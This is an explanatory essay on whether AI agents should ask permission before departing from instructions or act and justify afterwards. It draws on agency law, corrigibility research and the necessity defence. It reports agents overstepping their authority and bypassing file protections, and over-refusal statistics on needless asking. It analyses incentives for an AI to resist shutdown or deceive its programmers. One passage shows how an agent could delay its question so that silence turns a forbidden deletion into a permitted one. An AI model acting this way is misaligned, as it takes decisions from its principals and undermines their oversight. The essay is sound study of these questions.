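# Ask first, or act and explain: when AI agents depart from their instructions

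## What it means to ask first or to explain afterwards

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for someone by taking actions, such as sending emails, editing files, placing orders or running commands on a server. A language model on its own only produces text. It can draft an itinerary, but a person has to book the flights. Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that this passivity limits the harm a model can do, and that wider concerns arise once the system can change the world directly.

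The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*. The word comes from agency law, the law on people who act for others. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, gives the standard American definition, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and the other agrees to the arrangement. The principal can give new instructions, and the agent must interpret them as it reasonably believes the principal would want at the time it acts. An AI agent does not consent in the legal sense, and the threat of damages, which helps to discipline human agents, does not apply to it. Riedl and Desai warn against treating AI and human agents as equivalent. The legal vocabulary still fits well, and recent research on AI agents uses it.

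An agent's *authority* is what the principal has allowed it to do, which can be narrower than what it is technically able to do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example that being able to delete the files in a workspace does not give an agent permission to delete them. In traditional software, access controls specify precisely what is allowed and block everything else. People put such controls on AI agents too, but they also give agents rules in ordinary language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that these rules are easy to write and depend on the model's own compliance. An agent can therefore often break an instruction if it concludes that it should.

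### Gaps, mistakes and deviations

When an agent does something its principal did not ask for, it may have filled a gap in an unclear instruction, made a mistake, or knowingly disobeyed a clear instruction. The result, such as a deleted file, can look the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

No instruction can cover everything. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants to send a document overnight and sets a limit of $100 but does not name a courier. An agent that picks a $95 service over a $75 one because the cheaper service has been unreliable lately is probably within its authority. Lawyers call this implied authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the law, extends it to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as reproduced by Open Casebook. A mechanic who has agreed to repair the brakes can use a socket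 wrench without asking, but does not have implied authority to open a laboratory to develop new brakes.

AI agents constantly encounter gaps in their instructions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague queries into three groups: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing the vagueness. The first two let the user correct a wrong reading. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) calls for good judgment in situations that instructions do not address, and for faithfulness to human intent and oversight.

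An agent can make a mistake without any such judgment. An earlier version of the same document (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes an assistant that misunderstands the task, and deletes every file when asked to clean up a desktop, from one that understands the task but carries it out badly. The agent in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* made the second kind of mistake. Neither agent decided that it should override a rule, and better comprehension and more care would help in both cases.

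A *deviation* is an action, or a failure to act, that the agent knows or should know goes against an instruction. If the agent with the $100 limit spends $150, it has deviated, and a human agent might have to pay the extra $50. The motive also matters. Riedl and Desai also describe a buyer who gets $10,000 worth of widgets for $9,000, bills the full sum and keeps the difference, which is simple disloyalty. Among AI researchers, the comparable worry is scheming, where a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) distinguish this from *overeagerness*, where the model goes too far while trying to achieve what the user wants. The hard case is a loyal deviation, where the agent understands the instruction but thinks that breaking it would leave its principal better off.

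Much of what researchers measure as overstepping is closer to filling gaps in instructions than to departing from them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs and counted how often they did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, but did so in 17.1 per cent of the same scenarios when that statement was removed. Lim and Neo found that even an explicit ban did not stop every model. They put three models into coding sessions where a file's protection blocked an edit that the task required, then added a written rule against bypassing it. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did.

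It is not always clear whether an instruction forbids an action or just doesn't mention it, and people disagree about where to draw the line. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer-science students judge pairs of scenarios that differed only in the instruction. In one pair, an agent is about to move a calendar entry. The user has asked it to move the entry in one version, and only to review the calendar and report conflicts in the other. In 8 of 12 such pairs, most of the students would have let the agent act even after the narrower request. The ten models in the study were far stricter, and their willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the request was narrower. But a request to review a calendar does not forbid editing it. An agent has much less room to treat its own preference as an interpretation once a principal has said "do not".

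### The disk at 02:00

A simple hypothetical case shows the conflict. An agent is doing overnight maintenance on a computer system, and its principal has told it to delete nothing without confirmation. At 02:00 it sees that the disk will be full by 04:00 and that the system will then lose the night's orders. Deleting old exports (files that someone once saved out of the system) would prevent this. The principal is asleep, and the agent is 80 per cent sure that the exports are disposable.

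*Holding* means taking no step that breaks the instruction while waiting for an answer. Deletion is worth +10 relative to holding if the agent is right about the exports, and -30 if it is wrong. Holding therefore scores zero, but it is not harmless, because the baseline already includes the risk to the orders. The 80 per cent is the agent's own estimate, and nothing in the case guarantees that its estimates are reliable.

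The instruction covers this case. The words "without confirmation" suggest that the principal expected some deletions to be sensible and still wanted to decide on them. But the principal may not have pictured a night when confirmation might come too late.

### The options in order of time

The agent can ask and wait for an answer. It sends its question at 02:00, leaves the exports alone, and can still do anything else its instructions allow. If no answer comes, it will still be waiting when the disk fills.

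An agent can also decline to act and say so, without waiting for a reply. If its instructions forbid the action, it is obeying them and adding a warning, as when it reports that the disk is about to fill and that it will not delete anything. But an agent that was told to act departs from its instructions by declining, for example when it refuses to send a letter to a list of customers because it believes the list is wrong.

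In the remaining options, the agent deletes first. It can report the deletion at once, so that the principal wakes to a message explaining why and may still have time to repair the damage. Or it can explain only if questioned. An agent that then answers truthfully has not lied, but the principal must first realize there is something to ask about, and a missing export may go unnoticed for months.

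Current tests reveal more about whether an agent chooses to act than about what it does afterwards. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) shows models a proposed workplace action and scores whether they proceed or hold, counting every form of asking as holding. Pochampally distinguishes between acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact, and refusing. Separating the two kinds of asking is useful because an agent can know every relevant fact and still lack permission. Neither design distinguishes an agent that would report its action at once from one that would keep quiet until questioned.

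An agent conceals a deviation when it gives a false account of it, removes the traces, or words its report so that the principal will miss the point. No position in this debate defends concealment, because each leaves the final decision about the rule to the principal, who can, depending on the position, refuse beforehand, reject the agent's defence afterwards, or withdraw a permission given in advance. A principal who does not know what happened can do none of these. Agency law has a similar requirement. DeMott explains that a principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty counts only if the agent has dealt in good faith and disclosed the material facts. OpenAI's present guidance also supports disclosure. As summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it takes honesty to mean being truthful about what the model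 knows, does and is uncertain about.

### Overreach and needless asking

An agent that has to choose between acting and asking can go wrong in two directions. *Overreach* is acting outside one's authority, whether or not harm follows. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. All of them turn out to be unimportant, so Emily has lost nothing she wanted, but the agent made a decision she had kept for herself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has similar everyday examples, such as an agent that telephones the airport when nobody requested a call, or reads its user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the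 6,864 runs that Zhang and colleagues recorded, and more than a third of those cases came from tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm.

*Needless asking* is stopping to get approval for something the principal has already allowed or would want done. In one scenario from Serdar and Mertayak, a debt-recovery agent has a single notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process. Still, 24 of 30 model configurations held the notice back. The case resembled a notorious scheme that had sent unlawful debt notices in bulk, and the models seem to have responded more to that resemblance than to the evidence.

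Reducing one error tends to increase the other. An agent cannot look up whether its principal would approve of an action, so it judges from the evidence and acts when it is confident enough. If its developer requires more confidence, the agent will overstep less often but will also stop more often over things nobody minded. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) measured this with agents that operate mobile phones and have to answer pop-ups asking for access to data or functions. A stricter prompt telling the agents to deny anything not strictly necessary for the task nearly eliminated the unneeded grants, but it also substantially reduced the grants that the tasks did need. Serdar and Mertayak conclude that an agent becomes unsafe if it is tuned only against needless stopping, and unusable if it is tuned only against wrongful action.

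The trade-off is only a tendency, since better judgment can reduce both errors together. In Pochampally's figures, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 20.2 per cent of the cases where the human judges would have stopped, and stopped in 29.0 per cent of those where they would have acted. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 54.8 and 19.4 per cent, which looks like the same trade-off with more errors of the first kind and fewer of the second. GPT-OSS-20B did badly on both, at 58.8 and 25.8 per cent, and changing its threshold for acting would not fix that.

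Whether models are more often too cautious or too bold depends heavily on the test. Serdar and Mertayak found that models wrongly held 28.1 per cent of authorised work and wrongly allowed only 1.0 per cent of unsafe work. Zhang and colleagues give almost the opposite impression. This may be partly because the models in *SteerBench-Work* only judged actions, while Zhang and colleagues' models had tools and a job to finish. Pochampally tried both on the same scenarios and found that every model stopped to ask less often when it had to do the work itself, so a model that is too cautious when giving advice can evidently still be too bold when acting. For one model, the rate of stopping to ask fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent.

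### Three positions

Those who favour asking first want the agent to get *ex ante permission*, meaning approval before it deviates from its instructions, and to wait until it has an answer. Those who favour explaining afterwards would let the agent deviate when it judges that this serves the principal, provided that it then gives an *ex post justification*, which someone else can accept or reject. Those who favour *standing permission* want the principal to approve in advance a defined class of emergencies in which the agent may act, usually with a duty to report.

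In the disk case, all three want the orders saved and the exports safe. They disagree about how much to trust an agent's view, formed in the middle of a task, that breaking a rule would help, and about how much of a burden it is to interrupt people for approval. They also disagree about how much an approval is worth if the person giving it barely looks at the request, and about whether a principal who reads the agent's explanation the next morning has good reason to believe it.

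## The case for asking first

The argument for asking first comes largely from research on *corrigibility*, an AI system's disposition to accept and support correction, redirection and shutdown by its principals. The early work dealt with very capable systems that might stop people from switching them off, a more drastic problem than a full disk. But pressing a shutdown button is much like refusing a deletion. In both cases, a principal corrects an agent that was about to do something else, and the correction works only if the agent allows it.

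### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score. If the programmers got the scores wrong, they will want to stop the agent and fix it. But the agent ranks its options by its existing scores, and a future in which someone has stopped or rewritten it usually ranks low. So it has a reason to resist, even if it understands that its programmers meant something else.

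A corrigible agent, by their definition, tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes and as it builds other systems. Later work often focuses only on shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a leading version from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In this version, the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

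A utility function that produces this behaviour is surprisingly hard to write down. Soares and colleagues tried giving an agent one set of scores for ordinary work and another that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. They proved that if the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent will give up some reward to keep people from pressing the button, for instance by deceiving them. If it is too high, the agent will give up some reward to get the button pressed, and might do harm on purpose to alarm its programmers. Balancing the two rewards removes both incentives in their simple model, but it only makes the agent indifferent to correction.

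Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button. An agent with a reason to influence its programmers would still search for ways to do so that the penalties did not cover. Similarly, in the disk case, an agent with every reason to clear the exports and a penalty for deleting without confirmation could have an incentive to look for a step that destroys the files without counting as a deletion. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would have no such incentive.

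### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions under which an agent would prefer to leave a decision to a person. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once and bypass the human, announce it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but does not know exactly what that is.

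Call the value of the action to the human U. The robot has only a range of guesses about U, so acting at once is worth their average, E[U]. Switching off, or holding, is worth 0. Now suppose that the human approves the action exactly when U is positive. If the robot asks, the human receives U whenever U is above zero and 0 otherwise, which is the larger of the two numbers, max(U, 0). Asking is therefore worth the average of that, E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, it follows that

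E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Asking is never worse than the better of the other two options, because the human lets the robot proceed if the action is worth taking and stops it otherwise. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is already quite confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value to someone who can use it.

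In the disk example, the agent is 80 per cent sure that the exports are disposable. Deleting them is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is better than holding, so an agent with only those two options would delete them. But a principal who knows whether anyone needs the exports would approve the deletion only if nobody does, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The extra 6 is the expected loss that a refusal prevents. If waiting for the answer reduces the value of asking, asking is still better as long as the reduction is less than 6.

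The robot in the original game is unsure what the human wants, while the agent with the full disk is unsure about a fact, whether the exports still matter to someone. This makes no difference to the calculation as long as the principal knows the answer. But the principal's reply must depend on U. If approval were a coin toss with probability p of "yes", asking would be worth p × E[U], which is never better than the best of acting and holding. Asking a principal who approves everything without reading it is therefore no better than deciding alone. In the disk example, it gives 2, the same as deleting at once, minus any loss from the delay.

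### Principals who make mistakes

Real principals fall somewhere between perfect and random. Suppose the principal gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the right answer is yes or no. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e, which simplifies to 8 − 14e. This is more than the 2 from acting without asking as long as e is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so asking is still better when the principal is wrong two times in five.

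The margin is so wide because the agent has doubts and a wrong deletion would do serious harm. It shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. An agent that is certain the exports are disposable gets 10 by deleting and 10 × (1 − e) by asking, so asking is the worse choice if there is any chance that the human will err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with an error-prone human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result in a model where the robot must estimate the human's preferences from what the human communicates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it is supposed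 to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that always follows orders with one that uses them as evidence of what the human really wants and acts on that. In their setup, a human gives a series of orders, some of which are wrong. They proved that, with an accurate model of the human, the best possible robot does at least as well as an obedient one in every round, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. When the human made more errors, disobedience eventually brought larger gains, but the robot took longer to learn because the orders were less informative.

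This is a serious objection to blind obedience, but its force depends on whether the robot has the right model of what the human cares about. Milli and colleagues also tested robots with the wrong list of things the human might care about. A robot with irrelevant extra items on its list obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot with items missing obeyed too little, and could do worse than if it had followed every order. The disk agent could easily have items missing. If it knows about storage space and lost orders but not about the company's audit requirements, a rule against deleting old exports will look like an oversight.

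Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks its own model against them. A robot that uses the estimation method they recommend should almost always agree with an order when that order is its only evidence. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. When the model was missing items in the simulations, this robot did better than one that always trusted its model, and it did just as well when nothing was missing. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure the robots "err on the side of obedience".

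Asking partly avoids the problem that Milli and colleagues identified. Their obedient robot carries out a bad order without comment, whereas an agent that asks gives the principal a chance to notice the mistake and withdraw the order, provided someone is there to read the message. The agent with the full disk can point out something its principal may not have considered when making the rule.

### When no answer comes

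Let q be the probability that an answer arrives before the disk fills, and suppose the agent holds if none does. If the principal makes no mistakes, asking is worth 8q, which is more than the 2 from deleting at once only if q is above 0.25. If the principal errs one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.30. At 02:00, with the principal asleep, q may well be lower. If q is 0.1, asking is worth only 0.8, and an agent that asks and then holds does worse, on average, than one that deletes the exports.

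However, the advantage of deleting depends on the agent's own estimate that the exports are 80 per cent likely to be disposable. If the true chance is 75 per cent, deleting is worth nothing, and if it is 70 per cent, deleting is worth −2. An agent that holds when it gets no answer can miss a benefit but never causes the loss of 30. A principal who doubts the agent's estimates therefore has reason to prefer holding even when q is low.

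The agent can also try to raise q. It can phone instead of emailing, contact a second person with the authority to decide, or ask when the disk starts filling unusually fast rather than two hours before it is full. Each increase of ten percentage points in q adds 0.8 to the value of asking. While the agent waits for an answer, it can pause a job that is writing unnecessary logs, if its instructions allow that, or prepare the deletion so that it takes seconds once someone approves. These steps may gain time or solve the problem without anyone breaking a rule.

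Another policy is to ask, wait as long as possible, and then act if nobody has replied. This is worth 8q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 6q. If waiting does no harm, this policy is never worse than deleting at once, and better whenever there is any chance of an answer. On average, it does better than asking and then holding, unless an answer is certain.

| Chance of an answer in time | Ask, hold if nobody replies | Ask, act if nobody replies | Ask, act if nobody replies, as valued by an agent certain that it is right |
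|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

This policy rewards an agent for asking when nobody is awake. A question that nobody sees would achieve nothing if silence meant "hold", but if silence means "go ahead", it turns a forbidden deletion into a permitted one. An agent with accurate doubts would still rather have an answer, because 2 + 6q rises with q. But suppose an agent is certain the exports are disposable and expects its principal to refuse one time in five anyway. It expects 10 if the principal sleeps through the message and only 8 if the principal reads it. If this agent notices the problem at 22:00, it does best by waiting until 02:00 to raise it, and it can do this without lying. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks would have the same preference, because a refusal would stop it from finishing.

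The policy also changes the rule. The principal told the agent to delete nothing without confirmation, and silence is not confirmation. A principal may be happy to let the agent act after an hour without a reply, but the principal has to give that permission in advance. An agent that adopts the policy unprompted is deviating from its instructions, even though it sends a message first.

### An agent that no longer needs to ask

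In the off-switch game, asking is valuable because the human knows something that the robot does not. The case for asking therefore weakens if the robot can find it out in other ways. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, argues that an agent gains nothing by deferring once it has "fully updated", meaning it has learned everything it can about what its principal wants.

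Suppose the disk agent studies a year of its principal's decisions and becomes 99 per cent sure that the exports are disposable. Deleting them is now worth 9.6 and asking is worth 9.9. Asking becomes the worse choice if the delay reduces its value by more than 0.3, or if the principal errs more than about 3 per cent of the time. The threshold for the principal's errors was previously 43 per cent. The agent is no less loyal than before, and by its own estimate it is serving the principal better.

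In Arbital's version, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is right and that humans know which. It starts acting on the first, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and infers that the first must be wrong. It might then choose to shut down and let the humans pursue the right goal, since any compromise between the remaining two could be bad according to both. But it could instead avoid shutdown, gather more evidence about which of the two is right, and then pursue that one. If it expects to learn enough, this looks better than shutting down, so it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews the conditions for the off-switch result, likewise notes that an agent with other sources of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide.

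This matters mainly because an agent can be confident and wrong about what its principal wants. An agent that had learned its principal's wishes correctly could act without asking and do no harm, and Arbital accepts that a reliable way of learning human values would solve the larger problem. Soares and colleagues imagined a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Carey showing that an agent can also refuse correction if it starts with mistaken beliefs about its principal's values or rationality, even within the framework that was supposed to make it defer.

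The off-switch result also assumes that the agent is trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. Designers also cannot simply make their agents more uncertain as a safety measure, because too much uncertainty leads to needless asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to ask but becomes too inefficient to be useful.

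### Making deference the goal

One reply is to stop basing deference on uncertainty. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) argues that developers should make corrigibility an advanced AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) develops this into a research proposal for the large models that underlie current AI systems. The model's overriding aim would be to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. Any other task would matter only because the principal had asked for it.

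An agent that wants the best outcome for the exports has less reason to ask as it becomes surer of the answer, but an agent that wants its principal to remain in control has as much reason to ask when it is 99 per cent sure as when it is 80 per cent sure. Bypassing the rule takes the decision away from the principal even if the result is good. If the agent had a second goal, it would again have something to gain by avoiding any correction that got in the way of that goal.

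Potham and Harms illustrate the idea with many short scenarios, written to be shown to a model, and label the behaviour in each as corrigible or not. In one, someone tells an AI to make a factory more efficient. The AI reconfigures the machinery and raises the operating temperature without consulting anyone. Production speeds up, but after a week several expensive parts break and the factory stops. Potham and Harms label this behaviour as not corrigible. They give the same label to an agent that causes no damage. Its principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. Most people would probably approve of the donation, but Potham and Harms object that the agent was pursuing something other than its principal's control, and so produced a result that the principal did not expect.

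But their agents do not ask about everything. One notices an open refrigerator door, closes it and tells the principal. This counts as corrigible because the principal can easily reopen the door, while spoiled food could not be saved. Nobody had told the agent to leave the door alone, so it acted where it had no instructions rather than against them. When the principal later complains about being bothered with such trifles, the agent wants to ask how quiet it should be. The principal is busy for half an hour, so the agent waits, judging that nothing terrible will happen if it stays mostly inactive. Another agent fails the test because it asks detailed questions before every picture of a cat, then follows its principal out of the room to keep them involved.

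The waiting agent has an easier decision than the one with the full disk, because it loses almost nothing by being inactive for half an hour. If the principal never wakes up, an agent of this kind would presumably ask, do whatever its instructions allowed, and then accept losing the orders. Potham and Harms give a reason for accepting such losses. A principal's commands are part of the principal's power to correct the agent, so disobeying even once reduces that power.

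Deference does more harm when the principal is the one doing wrong, because it protects the principal's control and leaves everyone else dependent on how the principal uses it. In other scenarios labelled corrigible, an agent sets up a camera to photograph strangers without their consent, or kills a burglar after warning its principal that the act is irreversible. Potham and Harms acknowledge that such agents are not "perfectly friendly", and call for certified principals, audits and technical limits on some harmful actions.

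It is also unclear whether anyone can train such an agent. Potham and Harms hypothesise that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because an agent that wants its principal to be able to correct it has a reason to help remove its remaining flaws. The scenarios define the desired behaviour but don't show that a model can learn it. Harms told the podcast host Wilbin in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed, and wanted collaborators to change that.

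A related approach ranks several goals strictly, so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that a small set of values ranked this way is enough for corrigibility in a modified off-switch game. The agent cannot trade deference for a better result. The proof does not require the agent to be uncertain about its principal's preferences, so it avoids the problem of full updating. Developers would still have to get those values into a real model.

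### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a working agent makes hundreds, more than a principal can attend to. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this longer relationship. At each step the agent has a proposed action and chooses to carry it out ("play") or defer ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

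Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which, if an agent gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the human is no worse off. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which a change in either player's own behaviour changes that player's payoff and a single shared score by the same amount. An agent that gains by acting therefore raises the shared score. The human's payoff is that score plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's behaviour. Overman and Bayati add the "ask-burden" assumption, that this remainder does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking. Since neither part of the human's payoff falls, the human cannot lose.

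The ask-burden assumption fails when the principal benefits from being asked. A principal might have to show a regulator that a person approved each deletion, or might rely on the agent's questions to keep track of the system. An agent that skips the question could then raise the shared score and still leave the principal worse off.

The assumption of a shared score can also fail, for instance if the agent gets a private reward for finishing quickly. Overman and Bayati prove weaker guarantees for such cases. If the agent's and the human's payoffs never differ by more than δ, the human also prefers action whenever the agent prefers it by more than 2δ. With a δ of 3 in the units of the disk example, the agent would have to prefer deleting by more than 6 to guarantee that the human prefers it too. Another guarantee covers private rewards of at most κ per step and limits the human's loss to 4κ/(1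 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future steps count. If κ is only 0.1 and γ is 0.99, that limit is 40, so even small private rewards can allow a large loss over a long task.

The simplest way to satisfy the conditions exactly is to give both players the same reward, but then the theorem implies little more than that whatever helps one helps the other. It also compares the players' actual expected payoffs, not the agent's beliefs about them. An agent that is wrong about the exports can think it gains by deleting them when it does not. The theorem therefore supports letting an agent choose when to ask, provided that its incentives match its principal's and its judgement is sound.

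Overman and Bayati tested the shared-reward version on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with penalties for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one to play the agent and the other to play the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. An agent can evidently learn to ask selectively when the reward is right. But the designers had marked the risky steps in advance and built the reward around them, and a model trained alongside the agent stood in for the human.

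A real human may not understand what a question means. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, extends the game to an agent that knows something its principal cannot see. In one example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Its planned grasp would be worth 430 on a sound shelf, but here it has an expected value of −840. The operator knows only that about 30 per cent of such grasps are hazardous. The average grasp is therefore worth +49, so she would let the robot proceed even if it asked. In this model the robot can only proceed or ask. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot proceeds and the load is likely to fall.

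If both sides understood a question as a sign of danger, the operator would stop the grasp, and the pair would do better by 96 on average than if the robot always proceeded. The same applies to the message at 02:00. A half-asleep principal could easily approve "May I delete some old exports?", but would know why the agent was asking if the message gave the one-in-five chance that somebody still needs them.

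## The case for acting and answering for it afterwards

Even a well-worded question at 02:00 may get no reply before the disk fills. An agent that always waits for approval will then lose the orders, even on nights when its principal would have approved the deletion at once. People who favour acting first and explaining afterwards think obedience doesn't justify that loss, and their argument is much older than computers.

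John Locke made this case about rulers in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He imagined a house on fire with an innocent man's house next door. The law protects the second house, but pulling it down may be the only way to stop the fire from spreading. Locke thought lawmakers could not foresee every such case, and that an assembly, even when in session, was too large and slow to handle an emergency. He therefore wanted the ruler to have a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good without the law's permission and sometimes against it.

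Having to answer for its actions is supposed to restrain an agent that can act without asking first. A person who expects to defend a decision has a reason to check the facts beforehand, choose the mildest remedy and keep a record. The person who reviews the decision may also be better placed to judge it than someone asked in advance. A principal who wakes to a message about old exports has a few minutes to decide, on a phone. By 09:00 the same principal can read the logs, ask colleagues whether anyone needed the files, and consider the agent's reasons carefully.

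### The necessity defence

Criminal courts have long judged people who broke a rule for a good reason. The *necessity defence* is the legal claim that breaking a rule was justified because it avoided a greater harm. Morawetz, in his encyclopedia entry *Justification*, gives the example of a hiker lost in an ice storm who shelters in an empty house. She chose to trespass, but the alternative was worse.

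The best-known formulation of the necessity defence is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures to adapt. The actor must believe that the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm must be greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the law already deals with the situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence. However, Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence, and that the states with a version restrict it significantly.

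The Supreme Court of Canada set out its own, narrower rule in *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984). A ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska had mechanical trouble in bad weather, made for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared that it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. The smugglers were charged with importing the drug into Canada and replied that they had never meant to land there. The rule requires imminent peril, no reasonable legal alternative, and proportion between the harm done and the harm avoided.

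When an agent deletes files against its instructions, a principal who later reads its explanation can ask much the same questions a court would, even though the deletion is not usually a crime.

**Was the danger imminent?** In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada required a peril "on the verge of transpiring and virtually certain to occur", not one that was merely foreseeable or likely. The Model Penal Code has no such requirement, but some legislatures have added one. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* follows the Code's wording closely but inserts "imminent" before "harm or evil".

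At 02:00 the agent forecasts that the disk will be full by 04:00. The forecast may be wrong, for instance if a large job finishes early. If clearing the exports takes five minutes, the agent can keep trying to reach someone until about 03:50 before it has to break the rule. The requirement is therefore useful even when the agent is right about the danger, because it postpones the deviation until the last safe moment and gives the principal almost two more hours to answer.

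The jury acquitted the smugglers, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had failed to address whether the smugglers had a reasonable legal alternative. A person does not have to exhaust every imaginable option before breaking the law, only the reasonable legal ones.

In the *Latimer* case, this defeated a sympathetic defendant. Robert Latimer killed his 12-year-old daughter, who had severe cerebral palsy and was in great pain. She was not terminally ill, and there was evidence that a feeding tube would have improved her health and might have allowed more effective pain relief. The judges accepted that he had cared for her admirably for years, but found that his plea of necessity had no "air of reality".

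The disk agent would first have to try the lawful ways of reaching someone or gaining time. If its instructions allow it to move files, it could also copy the exports elsewhere and leave the decision about deleting them until morning. An agent that sent one email at 02:00 and deleted everything at 02:05 would have no defence. The necessity defence therefore requires an agent to ask whenever asking is a reasonable alternative. It differs from the ask-first position only once the agent has tried and failed to get an answer.

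Jurisdictions differ on how the harm avoided must compare with the harm done. In Canada, the harm avoided must be at least comparable to the harm inflicted, so a person who blows up a city to avoid breaking a finger would not qualify. New York's statute, which Morawetz quotes, requires that avoiding the injury "clearly outweighs" the reason for the rule.

Under the Model Penal Code, a judge or jury, not the person who acted, decides which harm is the lesser one, as *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains. But the Code allows for mistakes of fact. Morawetz describes a passer-by who sees an actor rehearsing the murder of Julius Caesar, thinks the stabbing is real, and tackles him. The passer-by can still claim necessity if his mistake was reasonable. The defense would not cover someone who argued that he valued a painting more than a stranger's life.

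The disk agent holds beliefs of both kinds. Its belief that the exports are disposable is about a fact, and it might be forgiven for being wrong if it had good evidence. Its belief that a night's orders are worth the risk to the exports is a judgment about what matters to the company, and that judgment belongs to the principal. Even on the agent's own estimate, deletion is worth only 2 more than holding, and a New York court would be unlikely to call that margin clear. If a backup reduced the loss from a wrong deletion from 30 to 5, deletion would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 more than holding, and the agent would have a much better case.

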